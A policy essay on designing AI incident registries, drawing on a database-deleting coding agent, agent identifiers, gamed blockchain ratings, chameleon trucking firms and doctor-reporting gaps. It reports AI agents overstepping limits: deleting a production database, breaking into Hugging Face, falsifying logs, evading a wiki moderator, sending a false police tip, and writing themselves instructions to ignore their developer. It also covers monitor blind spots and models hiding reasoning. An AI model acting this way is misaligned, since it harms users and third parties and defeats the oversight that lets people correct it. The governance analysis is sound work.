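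The loss probably required all of these faults. The database would not have been deleted if the model had asked for help, or if its token had worked only on test data, so assigning Anthropic 40% of the blame and PocketOS 60% would make little sense. A registry could instead record who was able to correct each fault and who else is exposed to it. Anthropic can train a model to stop when its credentials fail, which matters to everyone who uses that version. Cursor could have required a person's approval for deletions. PocketOS was responsible for where it kept its token, which matters mainly to its own customers. Railway's one-step deletion also endangered its other customers, including those who never use an AI agent.

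This also answers the excuses that developers and deployers are likely to offer. A deployer can't blame an incident entirely on the model, because agents are known to make mistakes and permissions exist partly to contain them. If a developer's ordinary customers often leave powerful credentials unsecured, the developer can't put all the blame on permissions.

Registries don't always record incidents this way. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". It names the model, Cursor and PocketOS but omits Railway and the token. Someone deciding whether to use Claude would learn something from it, but a Railway customer would not learn that the backups were on the same volume as the data.

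### The evidence needed to divide the blame

Ezell and colleagues offer a more systematic way to analyse such incidents, borrowed from accident investigation in fields such as aviation. They sort causes into three groups:

- System factors are choices made in building the AI system: its training data and feedback, the training method, its standing instructions, and the software that connects the model to its tools.
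- Contextual factors come from the particular job: an unclear task, misleading information, or tools that are broken, insecure or more powerful than the job requires.
- Cognitive errors are failures by the agent to notice, understand, decide or act correctly.

The agent at PocketOS made a cognitive error when it decided that a deletion would fix a credential problem. An investigator should also look for what led to the error, since Ezell and colleagues treat such errors as the last link in a chain that starts with system and contextual factors. The token was a contextual factor. Whatever inclined the agent to act instead of asking was a system factor, which might lie in Anthropic's training or in Cursor's instructions.

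Developers are mostly responsible for system factors and deployers for contextual factors, but the division is approximate. A deployer may write the standing instructions itself, and some causes fit both categories. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to put a cause in whichever category helps them find a remedy.

Investigators need three kinds of information to test these explanations. Activity logs show what the user asked, what the agent read, its written reasoning and the commands it gave. System documentation shows the model version and its instructions, and an investigator with access to the system could also rerun the task. Information about the tools shows what a token actually permitted, even if its owner believed otherwise. If a different model in the same set-up also deletes the volume, the permissions or the product's instructions are the more likely explanation. The model is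 the more likely explanation if Claude Opus 4.6 makes similar guesses in products other than Cursor.

An agent's own words are useful evidence but can mislead. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's written reasoning showed a plan to cheat by skipping some checks on its code. The same research found that penalising a model for such thoughts in training can teach it to hide them. An explanation a chatbot gives after the event, like the written "confession" in Crane's headline, is weaker evidence than its earlier reasoning or the list of commands it sent, because the model may simply be producing a plausible story.

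Prompts and browsing histories can contain private data, so Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what an incident report should include and what companies should keep for investigators who ask. Companies should also store logs where agents can't rewrite them, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified parts of theirs. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a proposal for managing AI agents inside companies, calls for tamper-evident audit records.

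In the PocketOS case, four companies would each have held part of the evidence. GovAI's proposed data-preservation rules are for frontier developers, so they would cover Anthropic's records but not necessarily those of PocketOS or Railway.

### Identifiers for agents

PocketOS knew whose agent had deleted its data, but when Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, OpenAI had not yet said that the agents were its own. GovAI therefore includes "more reliable agent attribution", the ability to establish whose agent did something, among its recommendations to legislators.

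Chan and colleagues (2024) propose giving each instance of an AI system an ID with two parts. The identifier is a unique string of characters. The attributes are any information attached to it, such as the deployer's name, safety test results, the agent's instructions, or a link to past incidents. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the aircraft's maintenance and incident history.

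With an ID of this kind, a registry would not have to choose a single subject. The ID could link to incidents involving one instance, one user, one dated version of a model or all its versions. It could also link to incidents involving a combination, such as every incident in which a hospital used the April 2024 version of GPT-4. A hospital buying an AI system would probably find a combined list like this the most useful.

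An ID must also lead to someone who is accountable for the agent. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues call this "identity binding". Someone first checks the identity of a person or company, then links it to the agent or its actions, much as a vehicle registry links a number plate to a driver. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and reveal it only when needed, for instance after harm has occurred. If an agent creates others to share its job, their IDs can refer back to the original. Login tokens and internet addresses are less useful for tracing responsibility because a token usually works for only one service and several people may share an address.

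Chan and colleagues (2024) consider three ways to forge or misuse an ID, each with a partial defence. An attacker could alter a genuine ID on its way to the recipient, which ordinary web encryption largely prevents. An attacker could also invent an ID and claim that a reputable company issued it, so issuers should add a digital signature. Finally, an attacker could attach a company's genuine ID to a different agent, and preventing this requires a verifiable link between the ID and what the agent sends. The 2025 paper adds that thieves could exploit weaknesses in the organisations that vouch for signatures.

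A genuine ID can contain false information. The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies but often did no checking, and one study found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than uncertified sites. A claim in an ID that a person reviews the agent's actions should be trusted no more than whoever checked it.

Agents can easily go without IDs. People who run a model on their own computers have no deployer to issue one, and websites can't easily demand IDs from agents when ordinary programs don't have them. In 2024 Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, in which payment services, for example, might slow down agents without IDs but would still serve them. An agent that has escaped from a test is very unlikely to identify itself, so IDs are most useful for agents whose operators want other people to trust them. IDs also create a privacy risk, since leaked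 activity records could help attackers pick out valuable targets.

### A registry that anyone can write to

*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five systems for listing agents and their tools. One of them, the MCP Registry, lets anyone read its entries but accepts new ones only from publishers who log in through the code-sharing site GitHub. A publisher who wants a name based on a web domain must also prove control of the domain. Such directories help users find tools and agents and check who published them, but they don't record how well an agent behaved.

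ERC-8004 is an attempt to record this. It is a standard for registries on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly, and it has been running on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its known owners and operators can rate it. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that people had registered more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain markets by October 2026.

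For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, along with the files they linked to, their costs and related payments. To find fake reviewers, they traced where each reviewer's account first got money and looked for groups of accounts with the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
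|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and a service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents whose scores those reviewers affected | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no valid ratings left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

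On each blockchain, a single top rating could lift the typical rated agent above 90, the score the researchers treated as a threshold for trust. An agent's owner could therefore buy a good reputation for less than six cents, and a rival could damage it just as cheaply. More than 98% of the ratings had neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task, so readers could seldom tell whether the reviewer had used the agent.

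A shared source of money doesn't prove that the reviewers were fake, since a legitimate company might set up accounts for many customers. Zhang and colleagues cautiously call the groups "candidate" campaigns. Even if the method flagged many innocent accounts, the scores would still be unreliable because of the low price and the lack of evidence of real transactions.

ERC-8004 bans owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around the ban by opening another account. The owner of a badly rated agent can also register it again under a new identity. Identities are transferable, so a buyer could acquire one that comes with good ratings. An owner can also keep the identity and change the description it points to, which leaves the old ratings attached to what may be a very different agent.

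The NPDB avoids most of this by restricting who can submit reports. A hospital or an insurer can file a mistaken report, but it can't invent other hospitals to confirm it. An AI registry could similarly accept reports only from verified customers, insurers and developers, and require evidence that the reporter had dealt with the subject. Some people with honest complaints would then have no way to file them.

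Zhang and colleagues suggest another remedy that leaves registration open. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if a chain of trust can cover it. If honest agents have extended a total of $20 of trust to a swindler's accounts, they still have only $20 at risk after the swindler creates a thousand more accounts that vouch for one another. The limit held in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities. But the scheme needs a set of trusted participants to start with, and although it limits financial losses, a customer cannot use it to find out whether an agent deletes databases.

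### Trucking firms that change their names

Organisations can also replace an identity that has a bad record, though it costs them more than a fraction of a cent. American trucking and bus companies register with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which gives each company a number and records its inspections and crashes under that number. A company with a bad record can close and register again under a new number with no history. Regulators call such companies "chameleon carriers".

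In August 2008 a bus crashed in Sherman, Texas, killing 17 passengers. The FMCSA had ordered its operator off the road two months earlier. GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) explains that before the crash the agency had no dedicated process for catching banned carriers that reapplied. A banned carrier could apply online with the same name, address and telephone number and receive permission to operate.

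GAO estimated the scale of the problem by comparing new applications from 2005 to 2010 with the details of every carrier registered since 1974. It counted an applicant as having "chameleon attributes" if its details closely matched those of an older carrier that had a motive to disappear, such as a serious crash, a fine or an order to stop operating. The number of these applicants rose from 759 in 2005 to 1,136 in 2010, and the six-year total was 5,640, or 1.7% of all applicants.

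By the end of 2010, 18% of these carriers had been in a crash that killed or injured someone, compared with 6% of other new applicants. Their crashes killed 217 people and injured 3,561.

Some of the 5,640 companies may not have been evading the regulator, since families re-form businesses after a death or a divorce and unrelated firms sometimes choose the same name. But GAO found that older carriers with a motive to disappear were about twice as likely to match a new applicant as those without one, so coincidence and honest reorganisation can't explain all the matches. The method would also miss a company that changed all its details. Some of the threefold difference in crashes could come from chameleons spending more time on the road rather than from more dangerous driving, because many new applicants leave the industry soon after registering, while a revived company may already have trucks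 and customers.

The FMCSA began vetting new bus companies immediately after the Sherman crash, and it began vetting household movers in April 2009. By May 2011 it had examined 5,777 applications and rejected 1,408, though not always because it suspected a chameleon. Another 594 applicants withdrew. In addition, 527 would-be movers changed their applications to freight, which the agency did not vet, and officials suspected some did so to avoid scrutiny. At that time, freight and other unvetted carriers made up 98% of new applicants.

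A chameleon company is much easier to catch before it gets permission to operate than afterwards. An applicant has to satisfy the agency, but once a company is operating, the agency must prove that it is the old one under a new identity. In 2012 it was unclear whether state or federal law set the standard of proof, so investigators gathered evidence to meet both. The fine for a first evasion was only $200 to $500.

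The FMCSA extended vetting to all new applicants, including freight carriers, in February 2016, according to GAO. A decade later, the U.S. Department of Transportation still estimated that there were "several thousand suspicious registration numbers tied to fraudulent carriers", according to *FMCSA's Motus* (Dills, 2026). FreightWaves' *Motus steps up* reported that officials had found 700 registration numbers at a single address.

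In May 2026 the government replaced the old registration system with Motus, which uses biometrics and data analysis to check applicants. Motus is also due to verify the identities of about 800,000 existing registrants when they first log in. In September, Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Pauses Biennial-Update Enforcement Amid Motus Transition* (2026) reported that the agency had stopped enforcing some routine updates while it stabilised the system, and that fraudsters had set up fake registration sites. Congress is considering further measures, including the REVOKE Act, which would let the transportation secretary deactivate certain registration numbers immediately, according to FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules* (2026).

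An AI deployer could change its identity more easily than a trucking firm, which has vehicles and depots that investigators can trace. If the two owners of the software firm that lost the retailer's orders closed it and opened another, they might take only their laptops with them. If a registry filed records only by company name, the next customer would find no record of the lost orders under the new name. To link the two firms, the registry would need details that are harder to replace, such as the verified identities of owners and directors, and perhaps the firm's customer account with the model's developer. The trucking experience suggests collecting these when a firm first registers or applies for insurance. A match should prompt a question to the owners about the earlier firm, since they may have had an honest reason to start again.

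## Why failures go unreported, and how to estimate the gap

Even a registry that can track a firm through a change of name depends on somebody filing a report. Reports go missing in three ways. Suppose the software firm's agent had deleted forty of the retailer's orders instead of four months of them. The deletion might go undetected. A clerk might notice it, assume it was a glitch and restore the orders, with nobody recognising it as something to report. Or the firm might know what happened and withhold it to keep the contract.

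These losses compound. To take some invented numbers, if people detect 70% of events, recognise 60% of those as reportable and file reports on half of what they recognise, the registry receives 21% of all events. If firms filed everything they recognised, the registry would still receive only 42%, because the other events were either not detected or not recognised as reportable.

### How many reports on doctors are missing?

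Before the NPDB opened, the federal Public Health Service expected hospitals to file 5,000 reports a year on restrictions of doctors' privileges, and the American Medical Association expected 10,000. Hospitals filed about 650 a year through 2007, according to *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight*, a 2009 study by Levine and Wolfe for the consumer group Public Citizen.

The forecasts may have been bad. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Reporting to the National Practitioner Data Bank* (1995) noted that they rested on little hard evidence, and found that about 75% of American hospitals had filed no privileges report in the registry's first three years and four months. By the end of 2007, after more than 17 years, 2,845 of 5,823 hospitals (49%) had still filed none, according to official figures.

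The 75% of hospitals with no reports by the end of 1993 mostly reflects how few reports there were in total. Hospitals had filed 3,154, or about 0.48 per hospital. If those reports had fallen at random on hospitals of equal size, about 62% of hospitals would have had none. By 2007 hospitals had filed 11,221 reports, nearly two each on average, and the same calculation would leave only about 15% without one, but 49% had none. Differences in size account for some of that gap, since a rural hospital with a handful of doctors may go decades without suspending anyone. But it looks as though some hospitals report and others hardly ever do.

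Differences between states also suggest that hospitals underreport. In the early years, hospitals in Nevada filed 8.5 reports for every 1,000 beds, while those in South Dakota filed 0.7. Ohio's rate was almost twice that of Illinois, and a difference in the quality of their doctors is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Levine and Wolfe summarise a study covering a longer period, which University of Washington researchers published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 1999. It followed 4,743 hospitals from 1991 to 1995, and only 34.2% reported even one action. The overall rate was 2.36 actions per 100,000 admissions, but among hospitals that reported at all it ranged from 0.40 to 52.27. Over the same years, state boards' actions against licences rose while hospitals' actions against privileges fell. The researchers thought it unlikely that hospitals had so few poor doctors. They suspected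 that hospitals were failing to identify them or choosing penalties too light to report, but could not determine the cause from their data.

None of this gives an underreporting rate, because nobody knows how many reports there should have been. The HHS Office of Inspector General listed four possible explanations for the low number of reports: there might be few bad doctors, or hospitals might be handling them in ways that didn't require a report, avoiding discipline altogether, or failing to send in reports that were due. Only the last breaks the reporting rule. Hospital and doctor associations objected to the inspector general's comparisons, and they had a point about the forecasts.

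### Where the reports go missing

The worst failures may never be reported. Levine and Wolfe cite evidence from an FBI raid that two heart doctors at Redding Medical Center in California performed unnecessary procedures on more than 600 patients between 1995 and 2002. State inspectors had found in 1999 that the hospital did not regularly review its heart surgery. One of the doctors brought in so much money that he could block reviews of his work. The FBI stepped in only after a whistleblower complained. Because the hospital had reviewed nothing, it had made no decision that it had to report to the NPDB.

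Failures also go unreported for the more mundane reason that people don't recognise they should be reported. GAO's *Veterans Health Care* (2026) examined how five government hospitals for veterans handled 104 doctors and other practitioners whose care raised concerns between January 2020 and July 2024. For seven of them, the hospitals never started the process of deciding whether to report them to the NPDB or a state licensing board. Officials either said they had misread the policy or could give no reason. Two hospitals dismissed a practitioner and wrote on the exit form that reporting to the state should begin immediately, but neither could produce evidence that it had.

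In another case, a hospital had concerns about a practitioner's clinical care but used a type of suspension meant for matters such as long illness. The practitioner resigned during the investigation, which should have prompted the hospital to consider an NPDB report. It didn't, because it had used the wrong type of suspension. Staff complained of too little training, and the veterans' health service had developed none on reviewing care or reporting practitioners. Of 28 reports that did go to state boards, 18 took longer than the suggested 100 days, and one took 763.

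The seven cases show that a report can go missing without anyone trying to hide it. They can't be read as a 7% rate of missing reports, because some of those practitioners might not have been reportable after a proper review. The veterans' department said it expected to determine by December 2026 whether they were. GAO chose the five hospitals deliberately to cover different kinds of facility, so its findings can't be generalised to the other 165 or more.

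People also withhold reports they know they should make. In a survey of physicians that Levine and Wolfe cite, 96% agreed that doctors should report impaired or incompetent colleagues. Of those who had encountered such a colleague, 45% had not reported them. A Rhode Island medical board official attributed this to a dislike of "snitching".

### Why the missing penalty mattered

Hospitals risked little by not reporting. Unlike insurers, they face no fine for a missing report. They can only lose protection for their peer reviews, and only if they show a pattern of non-compliance. By November 2008, eighteen years after the registry opened, the government had not imposed that penalty on any hospital. An official at the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, told Levine and Wolfe that the industry was well aware of this.

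Differences in state law offer a rough test of whether penalties increase reporting. Most states also require hospitals to report discipline to a state authority, but a study published in 1999 found that 33 of them had no penalty for failing to do so. A second University of Washington study, which adjusted for differences between hospitals, found that those in states with strong penalties were 40% more likely to have reported an action to the NPDB over five years. For 100 typical mid-sized city hospitals, this came to about eleven extra reports in five years, too few to close a gap of thousands. States that fine hospitals may also differ in other ways, such as having more active medical boards, so the penalties may not explain the whole increase.

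In 1999 the inspector general recommended a fine of up to $10,000 for each report a hospital failed to make. HRSA, which runs the NPDB, drafted a proposal for $25,000, but its parent department did not approve the proposal and it never reached Congress.

Asking a hospital about a suspected missing report seems to work in individual cases. HRSA staff told Levine and Wolfe that when they did this, they always got either the report or a satisfactory explanation. But they usually learned of these cases from news stories or court records, so they could ask only about cases that were already public.

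Another remedy is attestation, in which a named official declares that an organisation has filed every report it owes. A model law drafted in 1999 by the Citizen Advocacy Center, a patients' group, would have required hospital chief executives to submit a list of disciplinary actions each year or state that there had been none. The NPDB now asks for something similar when organisations renew their registration every two years. This should catch some forgotten reports, because somebody has to check before signing, and it makes it harder for a hospital to say later that it didn't know about the duty to report. But an official can sign in good faith and be wrong. None of the five veterans' hospitals could give GAO a complete and accurate list of the practitioners it had reviewed or reported.

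### Missing most reports can be tolerable

Doctors also underreport the side effects of medicines. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared the side effects reported to official schemes with those researchers found by other means. The median underreporting rate was 94%.

Drug regulators still get useful warnings from the remaining 6%. They may need only a few dozen reports to notice that a new medicine damages the liver, and it doesn't matter much which patients those reports describe. An incident registry for AI could work the same way if many deployers use the same model and a few of them report. A track-record registry depends more on complete reporting, because a customer checking the firm that lost the retailer's orders needs the report on that firm.

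### The agents on the German wiki

AI incidents go missing in all of these ways, sometimes within a single case. In May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training began posting on DseWiki, a German site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were working on timed research tasks and had permission to browse the web. They used the wiki as a message board to share answers with one another.

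Willison (2026) summarises the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. The agents tested another wiki on 11 May and began posting on this one on 24 May. On 2 June a human moderator removed the posts as spam. Two weeks later the agents made about 13,000 edits within a week. Some of them worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

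The moderator detected the incident within days but had no reason to think it was anything but spam. According to Stan's *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (2026), two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, recognised what it was in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. Reuters published their findings on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

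OpenAI had known about its agents' behaviour for weeks. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so, but this did not address whether executives had. The company argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour, and said in a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* that it was "past time" to define one.

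This is partly right, because no American law clearly covered the incident. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, notes that the EU code OpenAI had signed set no deadline for this kind of event either. But a missing standard doesn't explain why the company would not answer a direct question. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress had written to ask OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said it refused to tell them. The European Commission received a report on the wiki incident from OpenAI but would not say when, so a regulator may have known before the public.

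People found more agent activity once they knew what to look for. A German researcher had his AI agent search for the odd names and repeated phrases that the wiki agents had used in the published data. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that his volunteer group had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a school chemistry class. Most of the finds were only a few posts, many lacked independent confirmation, and the volunteers usually couldn't tell which company was responsible. Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the new finds pointed to activity before and after the period covered by the original report. That report had therefore missed part of even this one episode, and posts that share none of those names or phrases could easily remain undetected.

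### Event, detection and notice

When an incident is disclosed several months late, the company responsible may have been slow to detect it or slow to report it. To tell which, a registry needs to record at least three dates: when the event happened, when the company detected it, and when the company notified the people affected or the public.

On 18 July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). The police made the incident public on 9 October (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website*, 2026). They complained that nobody had told them about it for months (Landymore, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, 2026).

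The dates suggest late discovery rather than concealment. Anthropic found out more than two months after the tip, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), a brief article that relies on other outlets' reporting. If so, Anthropic can't have known before about 18 September, and the police had the facts within three weeks of that date. Most of the 83 days between the tip and the police statement passed before Anthropic knew there was anything to report. A law requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened only the remaining time.

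| Incident | Event | Company detected it | Outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | 24 May to 2 July | Some weeks before 4 September | Late August, through outside researchers |
| False police tip | 18 July | More than two months later | By 9 October |
| Task files uploaded to public websites | October 2025 and January 2026 | Probably March 2026 or later | 16 September |

The last row comes from six further incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September. In the two uploads, models put task data and an image on public file-sharing sites without asking the user. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates the earlier upload to October. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* states that the company had observed all six in the last six months. If both statements are accurate, about five months passed before anyone at the company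 noticed the October upload.

The other incidents would also have been hard for outsiders to find. One model searched public code for other people's access keys, then made up earnings figures when it couldn't get the real ones. Another wrote itself instructions to ignore its developer's messages, and OpenAI found 27 summaries containing such instructions.

OpenAI's new framework is aimed mainly at recognising cases. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety staff decide how much investigation it needs. The company promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complicated cases, generally those involving other organisations, have no fixed limit. Employees who think their colleagues have wrongly withheld a case can appeal to senior leaders, but this would offer little reassurance to the employees who said executives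 had told them to keep quiet about the wiki.

### What monitors miss

Developers and deployers mostly rely on software to monitor their systems, because no team of people could read everything that millions of users and agents do. But the software misses many failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of failures in cloud services that run generative AI, in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. That figure understates what the monitors missed, because the study could count only incidents that somebody eventually reported. The study also covered cloud service failures in general, so the share could be different for agents that end up on a police website.

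More sensitive monitors would not necessarily help, because they produce more false alarms, and staff who must check thousands of alerts a day can overlook the important one. Some harms are also invisible from inside the company. If a chatbot gives thousands of people slightly wrong advice about a benefit, each conversation may look normal in the logs, and the company will learn of the problem only when some of those people complain. Warning signs may also be spread across the developer, the cloud provider and the deployer, none of which sees enough to raise the alarm. AI has no widely used system for collecting near misses, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, so companies lack a routine for noticing the events that come before an accident.

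### Why companies keep their records to themselves

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, hoped in 2018 that companies and governments would build and share their own incident collections. By June 2026 this had largely not happened. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) blames the law more than indifference. To win damages, a person generally has to show harm, and an incident record is a written account of harm and its causes. A company that writes an honest one may have to hand it to the lawyers suing it. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and roughly two thousand similar lawsuits were pending. A lawyer at an AI company could reasonably conclude that it is safest not to write incident reports.

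According to McGregor, companies instead collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in a model. Engineers can fix a problem just as well from a bug report. But a company that files an event as a bug may never ask whether the law requires a report, so fear of lawsuits can make companies worse at recognising incidents.

McGregor's diagnosis draws on eight years of running the database and advising governments, though he offers no survey of companies to support it. The diagnosis only partly fits the wiki case. According to Stan, OpenAI was dealing with the fallout from the Hugging Face breach when it kept the wiki quiet, and embarrassment would be reason enough to do so. McGregor advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. That would make each company's products safer, but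 other companies would still have to discover the same faults themselves. Legal protection for shared reports might change this.

### Estimating the events that nobody reported

A method called capture-recapture can estimate how many events are missing from a registry without finding them. Biologists use it to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

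A registry can do the same with two independently collected lists of events. Call the length of the first list n1, the length of the second n2 and the number of events on both m. The estimated total is:

N = n1 × n2 / m

In an invented example, developers report 120 incidents in a year, affected parties report 80, and 24 incidents are on both lists. The developers' list therefore contains 30% of the affected parties' incidents (24 of 80). If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 120 / 0.3 = 400. The two lists together contain 120 + 80 − 24 = 176 different incidents, so 224, or 56% of the total, are on neither.

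Even if everything about the method is right, chance alone puts the 95% range at roughly 280 to 500. The bigger danger is that the lists are not independent. A serious incident is more likely to come to the attention of both the developer and the people it harms, so serious incidents crowd into the overlap and the formula gives too small a total. The remedy is to estimate serious and minor incidents separately. Suppose the invented figures divide as follows:

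| | Developers' list | Affected parties' list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 40 | 20 | 16 | 50 |
| Minor incidents | 80 | 60 | 8 | 600 |
| All, calculated together | 120 | 80 | 24 | 400 |

Estimating serious and minor incidents separately gives a total of 650 instead of 400, which means the two lists miss 73% of incidents instead of 56%. The separate estimates also show that almost all the missing incidents are minor, with only six of the 50 serious ones on neither list.

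Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If customers complain to the registry only when the developer has not already reported the incident, few events will be on both lists. Missed matches also raise the estimate. When one report gives a model's name and the other a product's, clerks may not see that both describe the same incident. If they miss twelve of the 24 shared incidents this way, the estimate doubles to 800. Reports therefore need exact times, model versions and the names of the systems affected. The formula also can't count events that neither group could have noticed.

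It would be easy to misuse this formula on the NPDB's own records. Levine and Wolfe counted 9,877 physicians with a report from a hospital, 25,136 with a report from a state licensing board and 3,566 with both. The formula would give a total of about 69,600 problem doctors, but that number means very little because hospitals must send copies of their reports to the state board, so the two lists aren't independent. The lists also record different decisions, and a doctor who deserves to lose the right to operate at one hospital may not deserve to lose a licence.

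GAO's review of the veterans' hospitals came closer to a proper comparison. It asked each hospital for a list of practitioners it had reviewed or reported, then read the minutes of the committees that oversee doctors' privileges. Of the 104 practitioners GAO finally examined, 16 were in the minutes but missing from the hospitals' lists. Estimating how many were in neither source would also require knowing how many were in both. The two sources would need to be independent as well, and hospital staff may well have used the minutes to draw up their lists.

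Outsiders can't do this calculation for AI incidents in California, because developers' reports there are confidential. SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so state staff could compare the two sets of reports and publish an estimate without naming anyone.

### Finding the missing reports

An estimate shows how many reports are missing but doesn't identify them. To find them, auditors can compare what an organisation reported with records it keeps for other reasons, as GAO did with the minutes. At an AI developer, they could sample the occasions when agents under test contacted outside websites and check whether staff had reviewed each one. Incidents like the police tip and the wiki posts should leave records of this kind.

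Auditors need the power to compel organisations to take part. In 2002 HRSA hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers to test how well hospitals reported to the NPDB. It offered volunteers confidentiality, an amnesty for any errors and a period free from further audits. Only three of the 42 hospitals it approached agreed, and HRSA abandoned the study. Many declined once they had confirmed that taking part wasn't compulsory. Hospitals that volunteer for such a study probably also have less to hide than those that refuse.

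People affected by an incident can report it without anyone's permission and have less reason to play it down, but they often see only a small part. The wiki's moderator saw spam, the Philadelphia police saw a tip from a member of the public, and neither could have named the company responsible. A registry should therefore accept incomplete reports, such as a time, a web address and a copy of the text, and ask developers to search their logs for a match. Von Arx and Byrd needed little more than the wiki's public edit history to work out what had happened.

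Legislators could go further for commercial customers and require both the firm that deploys an agent and the customer harmed by it to report a serious incident. This would cost more, and it would be unreasonable to fine a volunteer who maintains an old wiki for failing to report agents they mistook for spammers. But a retailer that has spent a weekend restoring its orders already knows that something went wrong and could describe it in a few lines. If the deploying firm reported nothing, the registry's staff could identify it from the retailer's report and contact it.

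## How people change their conduct to avoid a record

Some reports are missing because they were never required. Hospitals must report a surgeon's suspension to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) only if it lasts more than 30 days. A hospital that suspends a surgeon for exactly 30 days has broken no rule, and an auditor checking its reports would find nothing wrong. Since 1990, hospitals, doctors and their lawyers have learned exactly what triggers an NPDB report and found several ways to avoid triggering one. Fear of a record also affects larger decisions, such as whether to settle a lawsuit or operate on a very sick patient.

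### Thirty days or less

The simplest way to avoid a record is to keep a suspension short. Public Citizen's *Letter About National Practitioner Data Bank Deficiency* cites a 1994 federal study of 144 rural hospitals, 20% of which reported an increase in certain activities, such as discipline lasting less than 31 days. That figure combines several activities and covers only rural hospitals, so it doesn't show that a fifth of all American hospitals shortened suspensions to avoid a record. Some of the short suspensions may also have been appropriate penalties.

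A better test would be to count suspensions by length. Many suspensions of 28 to 30 days and hardly any of 31 to 35 would suggest that hospitals were choosing the length to avoid a report. The NPDB can't run this test on its own files, because it never receives reports of the short suspensions. The limit may also harm patients directly, since a hospital that wants to avoid a report has to let the surgeon operate again within 30 days, even if the surgeon isn't ready.

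A state medical board official told Public Citizen that hospitals also avoid reports by giving doctors a leave of absence instead of suspending them, or by changing the hospital's by-laws. Changing the by-laws can avoid a report because the NPDB distinguishes a judgment about a doctor from a general eligibility rule, such as a minimum number of operations. If a hospital raises that minimum and a surgeon falls short, he loses his permission to operate, but the hospital should not report it, even if the new rule applies retroactively. The by-laws would not show whether the hospital raised the minimum because surgeons who operate often tend to do better or because it wanted to remove a particular surgeon.

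Congress could require hospitals to add up the days a doctor is suspended in a year, which would catch a series of short suspensions. It could also abolish the limit, but then a doctor sent home for two days while colleagues checked a complaint might get a permanent record.

### Leaving before an investigation opens

Hospitals must report a doctor to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) if the doctor resigns during an investigation or in exchange for the hospital not investigating. The NPDB gives the example of an anaesthesiologist with temporary privileges who agrees to leave if the hospital drops several complaints about his care.

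It is less clear whether a hospital must report a doctor who guesses that an inquiry is coming and leaves without making any agreement. Under the NPDB's guidebook, hospitals should report a surrender of privileges "to avoid investigation". The law firm Hall Render (2019) objects that the Act covers only a surrender "in return for" not investigating, so no report is due without an agreement. The firm's reading fits the Act's wording better, but it gives both sides a reason to say very little. A chief of surgery can mention that a committee will soon be looking at some cases, and the surgeon can resign without discussing it further.

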